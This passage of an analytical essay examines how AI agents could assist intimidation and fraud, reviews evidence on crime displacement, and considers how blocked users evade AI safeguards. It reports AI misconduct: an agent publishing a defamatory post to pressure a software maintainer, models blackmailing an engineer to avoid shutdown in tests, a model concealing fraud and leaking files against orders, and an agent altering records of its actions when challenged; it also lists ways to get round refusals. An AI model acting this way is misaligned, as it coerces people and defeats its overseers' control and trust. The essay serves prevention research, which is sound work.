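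A safeguard that works can still raise merchants' costs. The payment company Stripe handles agents' purchases by issuing a virtual card that works only once, so a thief who copied the number afterwards couldn't use it. But merchants say the card counts as a commercial one and costs them more to accept, according to PYMNTS. A shop with thin margins might therefore prefer to turn agents away.

Hiring platforms have the weakest incentive to prevent theft, because if a worker unknowingly collects a stolen parcel, the retailer or the resident bears the loss and the platform may still earn its fee. A regulator could make the platform repay the loss if it had skipped a basic check, which would cost a careful platform very little.

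## Intimidation: which steps an agent could supply and how to stop them

Intimidation means frightening someone to change what they do. The offender may want money, a meeting, a withdrawn complaint or silence in court. Unlike a thief, who takes something, an intimidator frightens the victim into giving it up. Stalking also causes fear, but a stalker doesn't have to demand anything.

The main kinds of intimidation overlap. A threat is a statement that harm will follow. In extortion, the offender combines the threat with a demand for money, sexual images or something else. Exposing private information can be the threatened harm, or the offender can publish the information without threatening first and let strangers frighten the victim. An offender who pressures a witness wants the witness to stay silent or change their testimony.

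An extortionist has to receive something, and a bank or messaging company may see it arrive, but witness intimidation may end with nothing for an outsider to notice because the witness only has to stay silent. Measures to protect witnesses therefore have to work earlier in the offence. A prosecutor can also record a witness's evidence soon after the crime, which reduces the reward for frightening the witness later.

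### The seven scenes

A man in the United States, apparently without using AI, tricked hundreds of teenagers and young adults into giving him control of their social media accounts. He found private images there and threatened to release them unless the victims met his demands, which included sending him explicit material. He pleaded guilty to computer fraud, extortion and cyberstalking, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Online predator pleads guilty to hacking social media accounts and extorting hundreds*.

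Like stalking, this offence is cyclical. A victim who sends a new image, hoping the demands will stop, gives the offender more leverage for the next one, so the last scene leads back to the second. The entries for agents below are mostly hypotheses.

| Scene | What an agent could supply | What remains with a person | Who could interrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the person and the demand | Suggestions, or the choice itself if the agent oversteps | Usually the motive | The agent's provider |
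| Finding leverage | Scattered facts about the person | Secrets learned in confidence | Sites that hold the facts |
| Preparing the message or material | Text in any style, and false images | Very little | The provider |
| Delivering it | Messages from many accounts | Anything left at the door | Messaging platforms |
| Showing that the threat is real | Private details, or a hired errand near the person's home | Violence or damage | Police, hiring platforms, neighbours |
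| Repeating it | Messages at any hour, for weeks | The decision to stop | Messaging platforms, the recipient |
| Collecting compliance | Reminders, and checks that the victim has obeyed | Meeting the victim, or spending the money | Banks, police, anyone the victim tells |

### What an agent changes

A single offender could already reach many victims, as the man who extorted hundreds of people did. An agent would make this easier, which favours offenders who are bluffing. Suppose someone sends 20,000 threats they cannot carry out. If one recipient in 1,000 gives in and one in 50 complains, the offender has 20 victims, but the messaging platform has 400 reports about much the same message.

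An agent could also keep going after a person would have got tired or lost interest. If someone has scheduled it to send messages, it might continue after their arrest, so police who arrest a suspect should check whether any agents are still running.

An agent could use many accounts and write in a different voice for each, so that a victim thinks a whole community has turned on them. Using many accounts would also get around a limit on how many messages each one can send.

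Fabricated material may be the most important change, because a blackmailer no longer needs a real secret. In July 2026 someone in Sichuan, China, told police that a man they knew only online was trying to force them to meet him in person. CCTV News reported that he had used AI to turn ordinary photographs the victim had sent him into pictures of the two of them in bed together. He sent the pictures, then withdrew them and deleted the chats from his phone, but the victim had taken screenshots. Police caught him an hour after the victim reported him and detained him for five days.

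The offender may not need to know the victim. The Michigan man who pleaded guilty to cyberstalking in January had made sexual images of the victim from publicly available pictures. Such images may become less convincing as people get used to fakes, but that won't help a teenager much if classmates share them anyway.

### The Georgia student case

Federal prosecutors in Georgia allege that a New York man used fake images and accounts to harass a college student between January and March 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New York Man Faces Federal Cyberstalking Charge After Posting AI-Generated Nude Images*, he set up fake social media and email accounts, some in the student's name. He allegedly posed as the student to send racist messages to student groups, and repeatedly posted AI-made nude images. Other accounts allegedly spread the claim that the student was racist, and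 accounts on an online forum directed community members to the false material.

A grand jury indicted him on 3 June 2026 on one count of cyberstalking. He was 21 when he appeared in court a week later. There is no known plea, trial or sentence, and these are still allegations.

The prosecutors describe an attempt to intimidate the student and cause distress, but no demand, so the case fits the middle scenes of the script better than the first or last. Cyberstalking is an apt charge because it covers repeated conduct meant to harass or intimidate, whether or not the offender demands anything.

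The allegations mention AI only in connection with the images. They involve more than a dozen messages over three months, which one person could easily post by hand, so the case isn't evidence that agents increase the number of messages. It does show that protecting a victim's inbox may not be enough, because much of the material went to other students, who might have thought the messages were real and been angry with the victim. The college could have helped by asking the student about the messages before anyone acted on them, and by telling the groups that someone was impersonating a student.

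### Finding someone to carry out a threat

An agent can write a threat that somebody will come to the victim's house, but it can't go there itself. With access to connected devices, it might frighten someone at home. A credible threat of assault still needs a person who could carry it out, and criminals have been finding such people online since before agents were common.

Europol, the European Union's police agency, calls this "violence as a service". In April 2025 it set up a taskforce called GRIMM, which led to 280 arrests in its first year, according to the Associated Press' *Europol task force nets 280 arrests as 'violence for hire' spreads* (2026). The taskforce also identified more than 1,400 people with links to such violence (Euronews, 2026).

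Europol divides violence-as-a-service into four roles. An instigator orders the violence, a recruiter finds someone to do it, an enabler gives practical support and a perpetrator carries it out. TechRadar's *Europol cracks down on violence-as-a-service network* reports that police arrested 84 recruiters, 63 perpetrators, 40 enablers and only six instigators in the crackdown's first six months. Arrests don't show how many people fill each role, since people in some roles are easier to catch. But the small number of instigators fits Riehle's (2025) explanation in *Europol Tackles Violence-as-a-Service* that giving instructions remotely shields the people who order the violence. The Brussels Times' *EU Most Wanted list expands as Europol tackles ‘violence-as-a-service’* reports that one German on the list is suspected of directing killings in Germany from abroad.

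An agent could most easily take over some of the recruiter's work, because much of it is sending messages. Suppose an instigator relies on a recruiter, an enabler and a perpetrator, and each of those three has an independent 10% chance of going to the police. The chance that at least one does is 27%. Replacing the recruiter with an agent would cut it to 19%, although the agent's provider might keep a record of the conversation. There appears to be no documented case of an agent recruiting somebody for violence.

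Unlike a tasker who unknowingly runs an errand, a recruit for violence will usually know what the job is. *Internasjonal innsats mot voldsoppdrag på nett* (2025), a statement by the Norwegian police (Politiet), explains that young people join for money, status or a sense of belonging. Many recruits have no criminal record, according to Security Management's *Violence-as-a-Service Providers Increasingly Recruit Minors to Carry Out Harmful Acts*. A platform that only warned users about a job's true purpose would therefore do little to keep recruits from taking it.

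Recruitment offers several other chances to intervene:

- Social media companies can remove the adverts. Some online companies already take part in the taskforce. Recruiters use coded messages and tasks that resemble games, as a summary on the AMLP Forum describes, so moderators need up-to-date information from the police.
- Parents, teachers and friends can act as handlers once the conversation becomes private. They may notice unexplained money or a sudden trip to another city.
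- Police can look for the enabler, who may have to meet the recruit or deliver something to them.

A recruit who has second thoughts also needs a safe way to back out. A 15-year-old who has agreed to attack someone may be afraid of both the recruiter and the police. A confidential helpline could protect the recruit and warn the intended victim, but only if young people know about it before a recruiter contacts them.

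An offender can also endanger a target by inciting strangers to attack, without hiring them. The U.S. Department of Justice has charged a man who allegedly posted a video identifying an immigration officer and urged viewers to attack the officer when he was alone. Such a case has no private conversation or payment to interrupt, so the platform has to remove the post quickly and the police have to warn the target.

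### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent that called itself MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, popular software for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project requires the involvement of a person who understands the code. The agent then published an angry post about him. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had searched his past contributions and looked for personal information online. The agent's post accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and presented invented details as facts. The agent later apologised, but kept offering code to other projects.

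The incident only partly follows the script. The agent published the post without first warning Shambaugh privately that it would do so unless he accepted its code. Any pressure therefore came from his wish to repair the damage or avoid another attack. Shambaugh believes the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code, and he didn't give in.

It is still unclear who directed the attack. The operator came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment. They denied ordering the post or reading it in advance, and claimed to have sent the agent only short replies, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right, but no instruction to harm anyone. The operator didn't explain why the agent kept running for six days after the post appeared.

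Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. These are his own judgements, but he explains the evidence on each side. The strongest evidence that an agent was involved is its activity record. The post appeared eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of work that continued at regular intervals day and night.

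That record makes it unlikely that a person did everything by hand. It doesn't rule out that the operator ordered the attack, because they could message the agent at any time during those 59 hours. No outsider has seen the operator's messages, and the operator has an obvious reason to understate their role.

Shambaugh argues that the answer matters less than many people think, because either explanation means that personal attacks have become easy to produce and hard to trace. That is true for the victim, but someone designing a safeguard needs to know whether the agent overstepped or the operator wanted the attack. A rule that the operator must approve any post about a named person would probably have stopped an agent that overstepped, but an operator who wanted the attack would have approved the post.

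The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. Shambaugh wants a way to trace agents to their operators, and wants platforms to be required to enforce it. A platform could keep an operator's identity private unless a court asked for it, which would protect most anonymous users. But an operator could still register an agent's account as a person's.

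### Blackmail in simulated companies

Shambaugh compared his experience with tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that the original study, published in 2025, put 16 models in simulated companies. In the best-known scenario, an agent learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The agent can accept the shutdown, object, or threaten to reveal the affair.

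*Thought Branches* (2025), a study of how models reason in this scenario, sorts responses into six groups: acceptance, professional appeal, deception, whistleblowing, veiled threats and explicit blackmail. A reported blackmail rate therefore depends partly on whether the researchers count veiled threats.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96% of the time in one test, and that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never done so in the same test. Some of this large improvement may have come from training on similar scenarios. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the same work, discloses that Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had such training. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which hadn't had that training.

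Kutasov and colleagues also tried several kinds of training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured its average rate of misbehaviour across tests for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training on examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar scenarios reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also discussed the AI's values and ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advised a *user* facing an ethical dilemma. The last result is the most encouraging because those conversations differ greatly from the tests, so the improvement is more likely to carry over to real work.

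They think the earlier models treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs often do in science fiction. In another experiment, training on a large set of documents that emphasised stories about well-behaved AIs helped reduce the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Other failures remain. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested models from six developers in new simulated workplaces. In one scenario, a company founder was hiding a payment to himself from investors. GPT-5.5 helped him conceal it in one run. In another run, it sent information from his files to a lawyer and later warned the investors, even though he had told it to stop. The agent disclosed private information without permission, but this wasn't blackmail because it demanded nothing.

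Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures and ran each scenario only 20 times per model, so they warn against using their rates to rank models. A model that never misbehaved in 20 runs could still misbehave about 16% of the time, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

The blackmail test mainly measures whether an agent is willing to make a threat. The researchers supplied the secret and made the target obvious, so the test shows little about an agent's ability to find leverage. The test also concerns an agent acting on its own initiative, so a model that never blackmails an engineer might still write a threat for a user who claims to be writing a novel.

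### Comparing the safeguards

| Where it acts | Main measures | Most useful against | Lawful activity it could obstruct | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content creation | Refusing to make sexual images of real people, and requiring approval for posts about named people | Fabricated material, agents that overstep | Fiction, legal demands, fair criticism | Open-weight models |
| Delivery | Counting messages by recipient, and holding those from new accounts | Volume, persistence, many apparent senders | Complaints from real customers | Material sent to other people |
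| Recruitment | Removing adverts, alerting handlers, helping recruits withdraw | Physical violence | Vague adverts for casual work | Private and coded conversations |
| Victim's response | Saving evidence, telling someone, asking for removal | Extortion and exposure | Genuine reporting, if someone makes a false complaint | Fear and shame |

At the content stage, providers should put more effort into blocking images than text. Almost anyone can write "I know where you live", so refusing to write it adds little protection. Many offenders couldn't make a convincing nude image of a real person by hand, and there are few lawful reasons to make one without that person's consent.

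Text also has more lawful look-alikes. "Pay this invoice by Friday or we'll take you to court" is a demand backed by a threat, and businesses send such letters every day. An agent can check whether the threatened step is a normal way to settle the dispute. Going to court over an unpaid bill is normal, but telling the customer's husband about an affair isn't. A customer's threat to write an honest bad review unless they get a refund is harder to classify, and the agent should probably help with the complaint but leave out the threat.

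At the delivery stage, a platform should count the messages each person receives as well as those each account sends. If 50 new accounts each sent four messages to the same person, none would exceed a limit of 20 per account, but the person would receive 200. The platform could offer to put messages from new accounts in a separate folder. It shouldn't delete them, because they may be evidence. Somebody the victim trusts could check the folder for threats that need urgent action. Genuine complaints from new accounts would be delayed, but the recipient could still read them.

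Measures against recruitment are the most important of the four when the threat is physical, though they do little about false images or repeated messages. Police need to hear about a physical threat at once, from the victim or an AI provider. It is reckless to assume that a threat is a bluff because an agent seems to have written it, since the person behind the agent may also have hired somebody to carry it out.

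The victim's response can weaken extortion even when every earlier measure has failed. In the Sichuan case, the screenshots preserved evidence that the offender had tried to destroy. A victim should save the material before asking a platform to remove it. In the United States, sharing or threatening to share intimate images without consent is a federal crime, even if AI made them, and platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Removal doesn't delete copies on somebody's phone, so it also helps to tell a friend or relative early, which weakens the threat of exposure.

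This is a lot to ask of someone who is frightened. Shambaugh describes himself as unusually well prepared. He knew he was dealing with an AI agent, so he was less worried about a physical attack. He had already removed his personal information from data brokers, which collect and sell it, and had time to start writing a public reply the same day. A teenager with a sexual image to hide has none of these advantages, and may be more afraid of their parents than of the offender. Parents and schools can remove some of the offender's leverage in advance by promising that a child who reports a threat won't be in trouble for having sent a picture.

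## What happens to crime when one route is blocked

Displacement occurs when an offender who is blocked from committing a crime one way commits it another way or somewhere else. A parcel thief who finds lockers on one street may walk to the next, and a blackmailer who can't make a false image may look for a real secret. If displacement were always complete, a safeguard would protect the people who had it only by shifting crime onto others. Displacement is usually incomplete, but the evidence for this is much stronger for some kinds than for others.

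The table applies the six kinds of displacement to the invoice fraud, after a firm starts phoning suppliers whenever their bank details change.

| Kind | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Place (spatial) | Where the offence happens | The fraudster turns to firms in another country |
| Time (temporal) | When it happens | The fraudster waits until the clerk is on holiday |
| Target | Who or what is attacked | The fraudster looks for firms that don't telephone |
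| Method (tactical) | How the offender does it | The fraudster poses as the chief executive instead of a supplier |
| Offence (functional) | The type of crime | The fraudster advertises goods that don't exist |
| Offender (perpetrator) | Who does it | The fraudster gives up, and somebody else takes over |

The kinds of displacement overlap. For example, an offender who switches to a firm in another country changes both location and target. Displaced crime can do less harm than the original, as when a burglar takes up shoplifting, or more, as when a car thief starts threatening drivers.

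A measure can also reduce crime beyond the places, targets or methods it covers, an effect called diffusion of benefits. This happens partly because offenders rarely know exactly where a measure stops. If a few firms in a town start telephoning their suppliers, a fraudster who can't tell which ones they are may avoid them all. Finding the unprotected firms also takes effort, and some offenders decide it isn't worth it.

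### Why offenders don't always switch

The British criminologist Nick Tilley has a thought experiment that challenges the idea of complete displacement, in which every blocked crime moves elsewhere. He asks whether crime would rise if everybody removed all their existing security. Almost anyone would say yes, so some of today's security must be preventing crimes rather than displacing them. People who expect complete displacement usually think of crime as coming from within the offender. On this view, somebody who is disposed to steal will steal something, and a lock only affects what they steal.

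Rational choice theory predicts partial displacement. Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding Crime Displacement*, explain this with "choice-structuring properties", the features of a crime that make it attractive to some people and not to others. For stealing cash, these include the likely takings, the skill and planning required, the need for partners, the risk of arrest and whether the thief has to face the victim. An offender who loses one opportunity will switch only to a crime with similar properties. Most cheque forgers, for example, wouldn't turn to street robbery even though it also brings in money, because they would be bad at it and wouldn't want to do it.

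New identification procedures in Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports no sign that the fraudsters moved to any of the other crimes they might plausibly have chosen. When New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, crimes at the machines fell without a matching rise in robberies at banks or elsewhere.

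How much crime moves depends on the offenders as well as the alternatives. Suppose a new check stops a fraud that 100 people live on. If 30 of them know another fraud that pays about as well, they will probably switch. The other 70 would have to learn a new skill or accept more risk for less money, and many will stop. Career criminals and people with a drug addiction are more likely to switch than casual offenders, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, and they tend to choose places, targets and methods they already know. Even a determined offender needs time to find a replacement, and commits fewer crimes in the meantime.

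Burglars' own accounts are consistent with this. In interviews published in 1984, 43% of the burglars said they would look for another target if something prevented a burglary. Some of the others took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. These are self-reports, so they are only a rough guide to what the burglars did.

A weakness of the theory is that it can explain almost any result afterwards, because the two crimes can be called similar if offenders switch and different if they don't. It makes a prediction only if someone names the likely substitutes before the measure comes into use.

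### What 102 evaluations found

In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention that examined displacement or included enough published data for others to do so. One evaluation could include several observations, such as burglaries in the neighbouring streets and car thefts in the same street, so the 102 evaluations provided 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and diffusion of benefits in 27%.

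Thirteen of the evaluations had enough data to compare how much crime moved to nearby places with how much the measure prevented. On average, less crime moved than the measures prevented, so they were still worthwhile. This is the best evidence in the review because it compares amounts of crime, but it covers only displacement to other places.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing breaks down 572 of the observations by kind.

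| Kind | Observations | Showed displacement | Showed diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (35%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

The near-tie in the last row combines two opposite results. Diffusion was much more common than displacement for place, by 100 observations to 62, but displacement was more common for offence, target, method and time together, by 84 to 52 out of 300. The reassuring average therefore depends on the results for place, and moving between places is the kind of displacement least like switching from one piece of software to another.

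The other kinds of displacement were only slightly more common than displacement to another place, appearing in 28% of observations compared with 23%. The larger difference was in diffusion, which appeared in 17%, compared with 37% for place. An offender who is unsure how far a police patrol extends may avoid the whole neighbourhood, but that uncertainty is less likely to protect a different type of target or stop a different method. Changing method is probably the closest match to changing software, but there are only 49 observations of it, mostly from evaluations whose designs couldn't measure it reliably.

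These figures also count observations rather than crimes, so an observation in which two burglaries moved to the next street has the same weight as one in which 200 did. Two reviewers independently recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement, which is a low standard. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* warns that many of the evaluations had designs too weak to establish whether displacement occurred, and that a few offered no data to support what they reported. The evaluations would also miss any displacement to another police force's area or to crimes that victims seldom report.

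The figures don't cover new offenders. In a companion review, *Pull, Push, and Expansion of Situational Crime Prevention Evaluation*, Guerette (2009) examined 206 evaluations from 1970 to 2007 and found none that had checked whether other people replaced the offenders who stopped. The lack of evidence therefore doesn't tell us how often this happens. Replacement could matter a great deal in a trade with steady customers. If police arrest a drug dealer whose customers still want drugs, another dealer has a reason to move in.

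One case has since emerged at the port of Rotterdam, where workers became involved in cocaine trafficking after the port tightened its security. Some gave smugglers information or access cards, and others helped them get past the checks. Because the new measures made it harder for outsiders to get in, workers who already had access became more valuable to smugglers.

The Rotterdam case comes from *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a newer review by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. It covers studies published up to March 2021, and 38 of its 69 studies (55%) found some displacement. That is less reassuring than the earlier figure, but it counts whole studies, and a study that makes several checks has several chances to find displacement. If each check had an independent 26% chance of finding it, a study with three checks would find at least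 one case 59% of the time. The two reviews are therefore more compatible than they look, although CREST also included police patrols, which Guerette and Bowers mostly left out.

CREST concludes that diffusion is more likely than displacement, because 30 of the 33 studies that measured diffusion found it. I would put little weight on that comparison, because fewer than half as many studies measured diffusion as displacement, and researchers may have been more likely to report diffusion when they had already noticed crime falling nearby.

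Most of CREST's evidence of displacement was of crime moving to another place, which 28 of the 38 studies reported. Other kinds of displacement appeared much less often. In one study, home burglaries fell but business burglaries rose after householders marked their property so that police could identify it. In another, robbery and thefts of vehicles and bicycles rose after new security devices against burglary were introduced.

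Offenders can also change their methods while crime falls. When gates closed off the alleys behind houses in Liverpool, burglars began to enter from the front more often, though not straight away, but total burglaries still fell substantially. To detect both effects, an evaluation had to run for more than a few weeks and track total burglaries as well as the point of entry.

### Police patrols and the next street

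The most rigorous studies of displacement deal with policing. A meta-analysis published in 2011 found 44 studies of policing focused on small areas, such as extra patrols, crackdowns and projects to solve a particular local problem. Sixteen had usable figures for the targeted area, the surrounding streets and a comparison area. Some of these reported several results, so the reviewers did the calculation twice, once with the most favourable result from each study and once with the least favourable.

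With the favourable results, crime was about 28% lower in the policed areas and about 12% lower in the surrounding streets than expected from the comparison areas. With the unfavourable results, the reductions were about 13% and 4%, and the 4% reduction could easily be due to chance. Neither calculation showed an overall rise in crime in the surrounding streets. Projects to solve a local problem were more likely to spread their benefits than those that only added officers.

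Most of those studies had looked at displacement as an afterthought. *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2010) summarises the results of an experiment in Jersey City, New Jersey, that was designed to detect it. The researchers chose one small area with a lot of street prostitution and another with a lot of drug dealing and violence, and police worked intensively in both. Around each area the researchers drew two rings of streets, one next to it and one slightly further out. Officers were told not to bring extra attention to either ring.

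Trained observers then made more than 6,000 visits of 20 minutes each to record street activity. In the first month, prostitution in the target area fell by almost 70%. After adjustment for citywide trends, it also fell by 63% in the inner ring and 55% in the outer one. Observed drug activity in the other target area fell by 55% in the first month. It seemed to fall in the surrounding rings too, but there had been so little there to begin with that these falls were not statistically significant.

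The researchers also interviewed people the police had arrested, which few studies of displacement have done. Only three of those involved in prostitution and six of the 51 arrested at the drug site said they had moved. Most lived near where they worked, knew people there and felt safer in familiar streets. Dealers also stayed because other areas already had dealers. One said, "You can't deal in areas you aren't living in; it ain't your turf."

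However, Weisburd and colleagues found that it was "not uncommon" for offenders to stay in the area and change their methods. Some women arranged to meet clients in advance to avoid waiting on the street. A few worked very late at night or very early in the morning. One tried selling drugs, but used them herself and fell out with her supplier. The researchers regard the move indoors as a partial success because it reduced disorder on the street. But moving indoors would also have made the remaining prostitution harder for their observers to see.

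The experiment had only two sites and no comparison sites, so the evidence against displacement depends partly on the adjustment for citywide trends. It also concerned two trades in which moving is unusually difficult. Offenders stayed because they knew their own streets and faced rival dealers elsewhere, constraints that don't apply to someone who commits fraud from a laptop.

Later reviews have mostly confirmed the finding for places. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a 2014 review of 43 studies in medium-sized and large areas, concluded that displacement was not common there either. An evaluation of a British programme to improve poor neighbourhoods found diffusion in 23% of the 383 zones around them, displacement in 2% and neither in the rest. Braga (2024), in *Disorder policing to reduce crime*, combined 56 studies of policing aimed at disorder, nearly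 twice as many as the previous review, and again found that reductions in crime spread to surrounding areas. The idea that crime simply moves around the corner now has very little support, but these reviews provide little evidence about whether offenders switch tools.

### Car immobilisers

Car theft is a closer comparison, because a technical measure blocked one method and left others open. The European Union made immobilisers compulsory in new cars from 1998, but thieves could easily switch to older cars. Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, used the rule to separate the device's effect from other possible causes of a fall in theft. The published version, *The engine immobiliser*, estimates that car theft fell by 40%, after allowing for thefts that moved to cars without the device. Preventing one theft took 34 immobilisers at about €50 each, for a total cost of about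 €1,700.

Immobilisers took years to have their full effect on car theft. Russell Webster, who writes about drugs and crime, summarises research by Nick Morgan and colleagues that compared countries where immobilisers became standard at different times. At first they had a limited effect, because thieves switched to older cars. Thefts fell steeply once most cars had an immobiliser.

If one car in ten has an immobiliser, a thief who picks cars at random will need 1.1 attempts on average to find a car without one. If nine in ten have immobilisers, the thief will need ten attempts on average, each with some risk of being seen. A measure that covers a tenth of the targets may therefore seem to have failed, although it would work well if it covered nearly all of them.

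The United States had a similar experience, with its vehicle theft rate falling by 80% between 1990 and 2020. Farrell found in *The Great American Car Crime Decline* that thefts of vehicles with immobilisers fell by 80% relative to a matched group of other vehicles. Thefts of the new, secure vehicles began to fall before thefts of older ones. If Americans had just become less inclined to steal cars, thefts of both would probably have begun to fall at about the same time. The later fall in thefts of older cars may have been a diffusion of benefits, perhaps because fewer young people were learning to steal cars, but this is less certain.

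Thieves found other methods, such as stealing the keys and, later, exploiting weaknesses in keyless entry systems. These methods need a visit to the owner's home or special equipment, so they suit professionals better than joyriders. Cars without immobilisers also remained easy to steal. Many Kia and Hyundai cars sold in the United States before late 2021 had none, and thefts of them rose sharply after videos about the weakness spread online. The thefts involved a new group of mostly young offenders, who did not need professional skills.

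### Chip cards

Payment cards show what can happen when the alternative route is growing. Britain introduced chip-and-PIN cards in the mid-2000s, which made copied or stolen cards much harder to use in shops. According to card industry figures, fraud losses in British shops fell from about £220 million in 2004 to £100 million in 2008. Over the same period, losses on purchases made by phone, by post or online rose from about £150 million to £330 million, because a chip offers no protection when the buyer only has to give the card number. Criminals also used copies of British cards abroad, in countries where machines still read the magnetic stripe.

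Total losses rose by about a fifth, from £505 million to £610 million. Online shopping was growing quickly, so some of the increase would have happened with the old cards too, and the rise doesn't prove that chips merely moved the fraud. Without chips, Britain might have had both the online fraud and the shop fraud. We can't tell from these figures how much of the online fraud came from people who used to copy cards.

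By 2011 the total had fallen to about £340 million, after banks and retailers added checks to online purchases and more countries adopted chips. The chip produced a lasting reduction in one kind of fraud, but total losses fell well below their starting point only after the main alternatives also became harder.

### Closing online markets and attack services

Switching between online criminal businesses is the closest comparison to switching between pieces of software, since customers can change supplier without leaving home. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019) tracked Bitcoin payments on 31 large markets for illegal goods between 2013 and 2019. Twenty-four closed abruptly, some after police raids and others because of scams. After each closure, the total value of trade across the markets fell only temporarily, because users quickly moved to other markets that were already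 open.

In July 2017 police closed two of the largest dark web markets, AlphaBay and Hansa. *Characterizing Activity on the Deep and Dark Web* (2019) found that, a week after Hansa closed, forums about a third market, Dream Market, had more posts than at any other time. The timing suggests that users were moving to Dream Market, though posts are weaker evidence than payments because people may discuss a market without buying anything there.

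Displacement was almost certain, so Dutch police secretly took control of Hansa, where people were likely to go, before AlphaBay closed. They then collected information about the buyers and sellers who arrived from AlphaBay.

Booters are services that let customers pay to flood a website with traffic until it stops working. In December 2018 the FBI seized the web addresses of 15 of them. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that within three days, one service's new address was among the million most popular sites in the world. That address had existed since June but was unused until the seizure, which suggests that the operator had prepared for a seizure.

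A larger international operation began in December 2022 and seized booters in two waves. According to *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), some operators gave up, some waited a few days to see what would happen, and some promised to return but never did. Those who came back after the second wave needed less time to get a newly bought address working, presumably because they had learned from the first. The returning sites lost most of their visitors, but the worldwide fall in attacks lasted about six weeks at most.

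Of these measures, only immobilisers clearly produced a large and lasting fall in the whole category of crime. Chips did so only for fraud in shops, and the closures mainly led people to switch to rivals. Coverage probably explains much of the difference. The European rule applied to every manufacturer, and the supply of unprotected cars shrank each year as old ones were scrapped. A raid removed one market but left its rivals open, selling the same goods to the same customers. Closed sites were also easy to replace, since a booter could return with a new web address, whereas nobody could put a new supply of cars without immobilisers on the road.

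## Predicting and measuring displacement from AI safeguards

A fraudster whose AI agent refuses to prepare a false invoice can respond in at least seven ways. Before introducing a safeguard, a provider should write down which of these responses it expects, so that it knows where to look for displacement afterwards.

| Response | What it costs the fraudster | Who might still notice |
|---|---|---|
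| Rewording the request | A few minutes | The same provider, which has a record of the refusal |
| Opening another account | More, if the provider checks identities | The same provider, if it can link the accounts |
| Going to another provider | A subscription, and the work of moving files and settings | The new provider, which knows nothing about the refusal |
| Running an open-weight model | A suitable computer and some technical skill | Perhaps nobody until the invoice arrives |
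| Using ordinary software | Time, and perhaps a less convincing invoice | The firm that receives it |
| Hiring a person | A fee, and the risk that they go to the police | The person, and any platform that arranged the job |
| Giving up | The money from the fraud | Nobody needs to |

The provider can count people who reword a request or open another account, because they stay on its service. People who go elsewhere stop appearing in its records, as do people who give up.

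Displacement can make a safeguard look much better than it is. Suppose 100 fraudsters each send one invoice, and the agent starts refusing to prepare them. Forty reword the request and get their invoice, 15 get one from another model, 20 write it by hand and 25 give up. The provider would see a 60% fall in the number of fraudsters its agent helped. In the earlier five-scene example, 19.4% of attempts succeeded with an agent's help and 9.7% without it. At those rates, completed frauds would fall by only 35%, from about 19 to 13.

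### How easily a blocked user can switch

Switching is probably easier with software than in street crime. The drug dealers in Jersey City stayed where they were because they knew the streets and had rivals elsewhere. A fraudster can open another assistant in a new browser tab, describe the job in the same words and find out within minutes whether it will help. The fraudster can expect about the same money and risk of arrest, and still never has to face the victim. Cornish and Clarke argue that offenders switch under these conditions.

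An agent can also look for alternatives itself, so the offender may not notice that something was blocked. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose agents checked whether security products had detected the group's software. If they had, the agents rebuilt the software and checked again until it went undetected. Responding to each new detection used to take such a group days of skilled work, much of which is no longer needed.

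In that case people had told the agents to persist. Lemieux and Abouzeid also found what they call "displacement-like sequences" in incidents that nobody had directed. After OpenAI rebuilt the software store that its agents had been using as a noticeboard, the agents recreated the noticeboard within four days. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, an agent challenged about its actions altered the record of them and considered adopting a new identity. Lemieux and Abouzeid recommend checking for displacement after every countermeasure.

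Those sequences show that agents can find another route, but they provide little evidence of how many human offenders would. OpenAI rebuilt the store because of an outage, so the agents that lost the noticeboard weren't getting around a safeguard. The sequences also lack a comparison with unobstructed agents, which may change course often too.

Some users will switch less than a street offender would. A refusal that only delays someone who wants to send a cruel message at midnight could be enough, because they may feel differently by morning, but a professional fraudster will try again the next day. This is a guess based on other offenders, such as the burglars who gave up for the day after a setback, because nobody appears to have studied what impulsive users do after an AI model refuses them.

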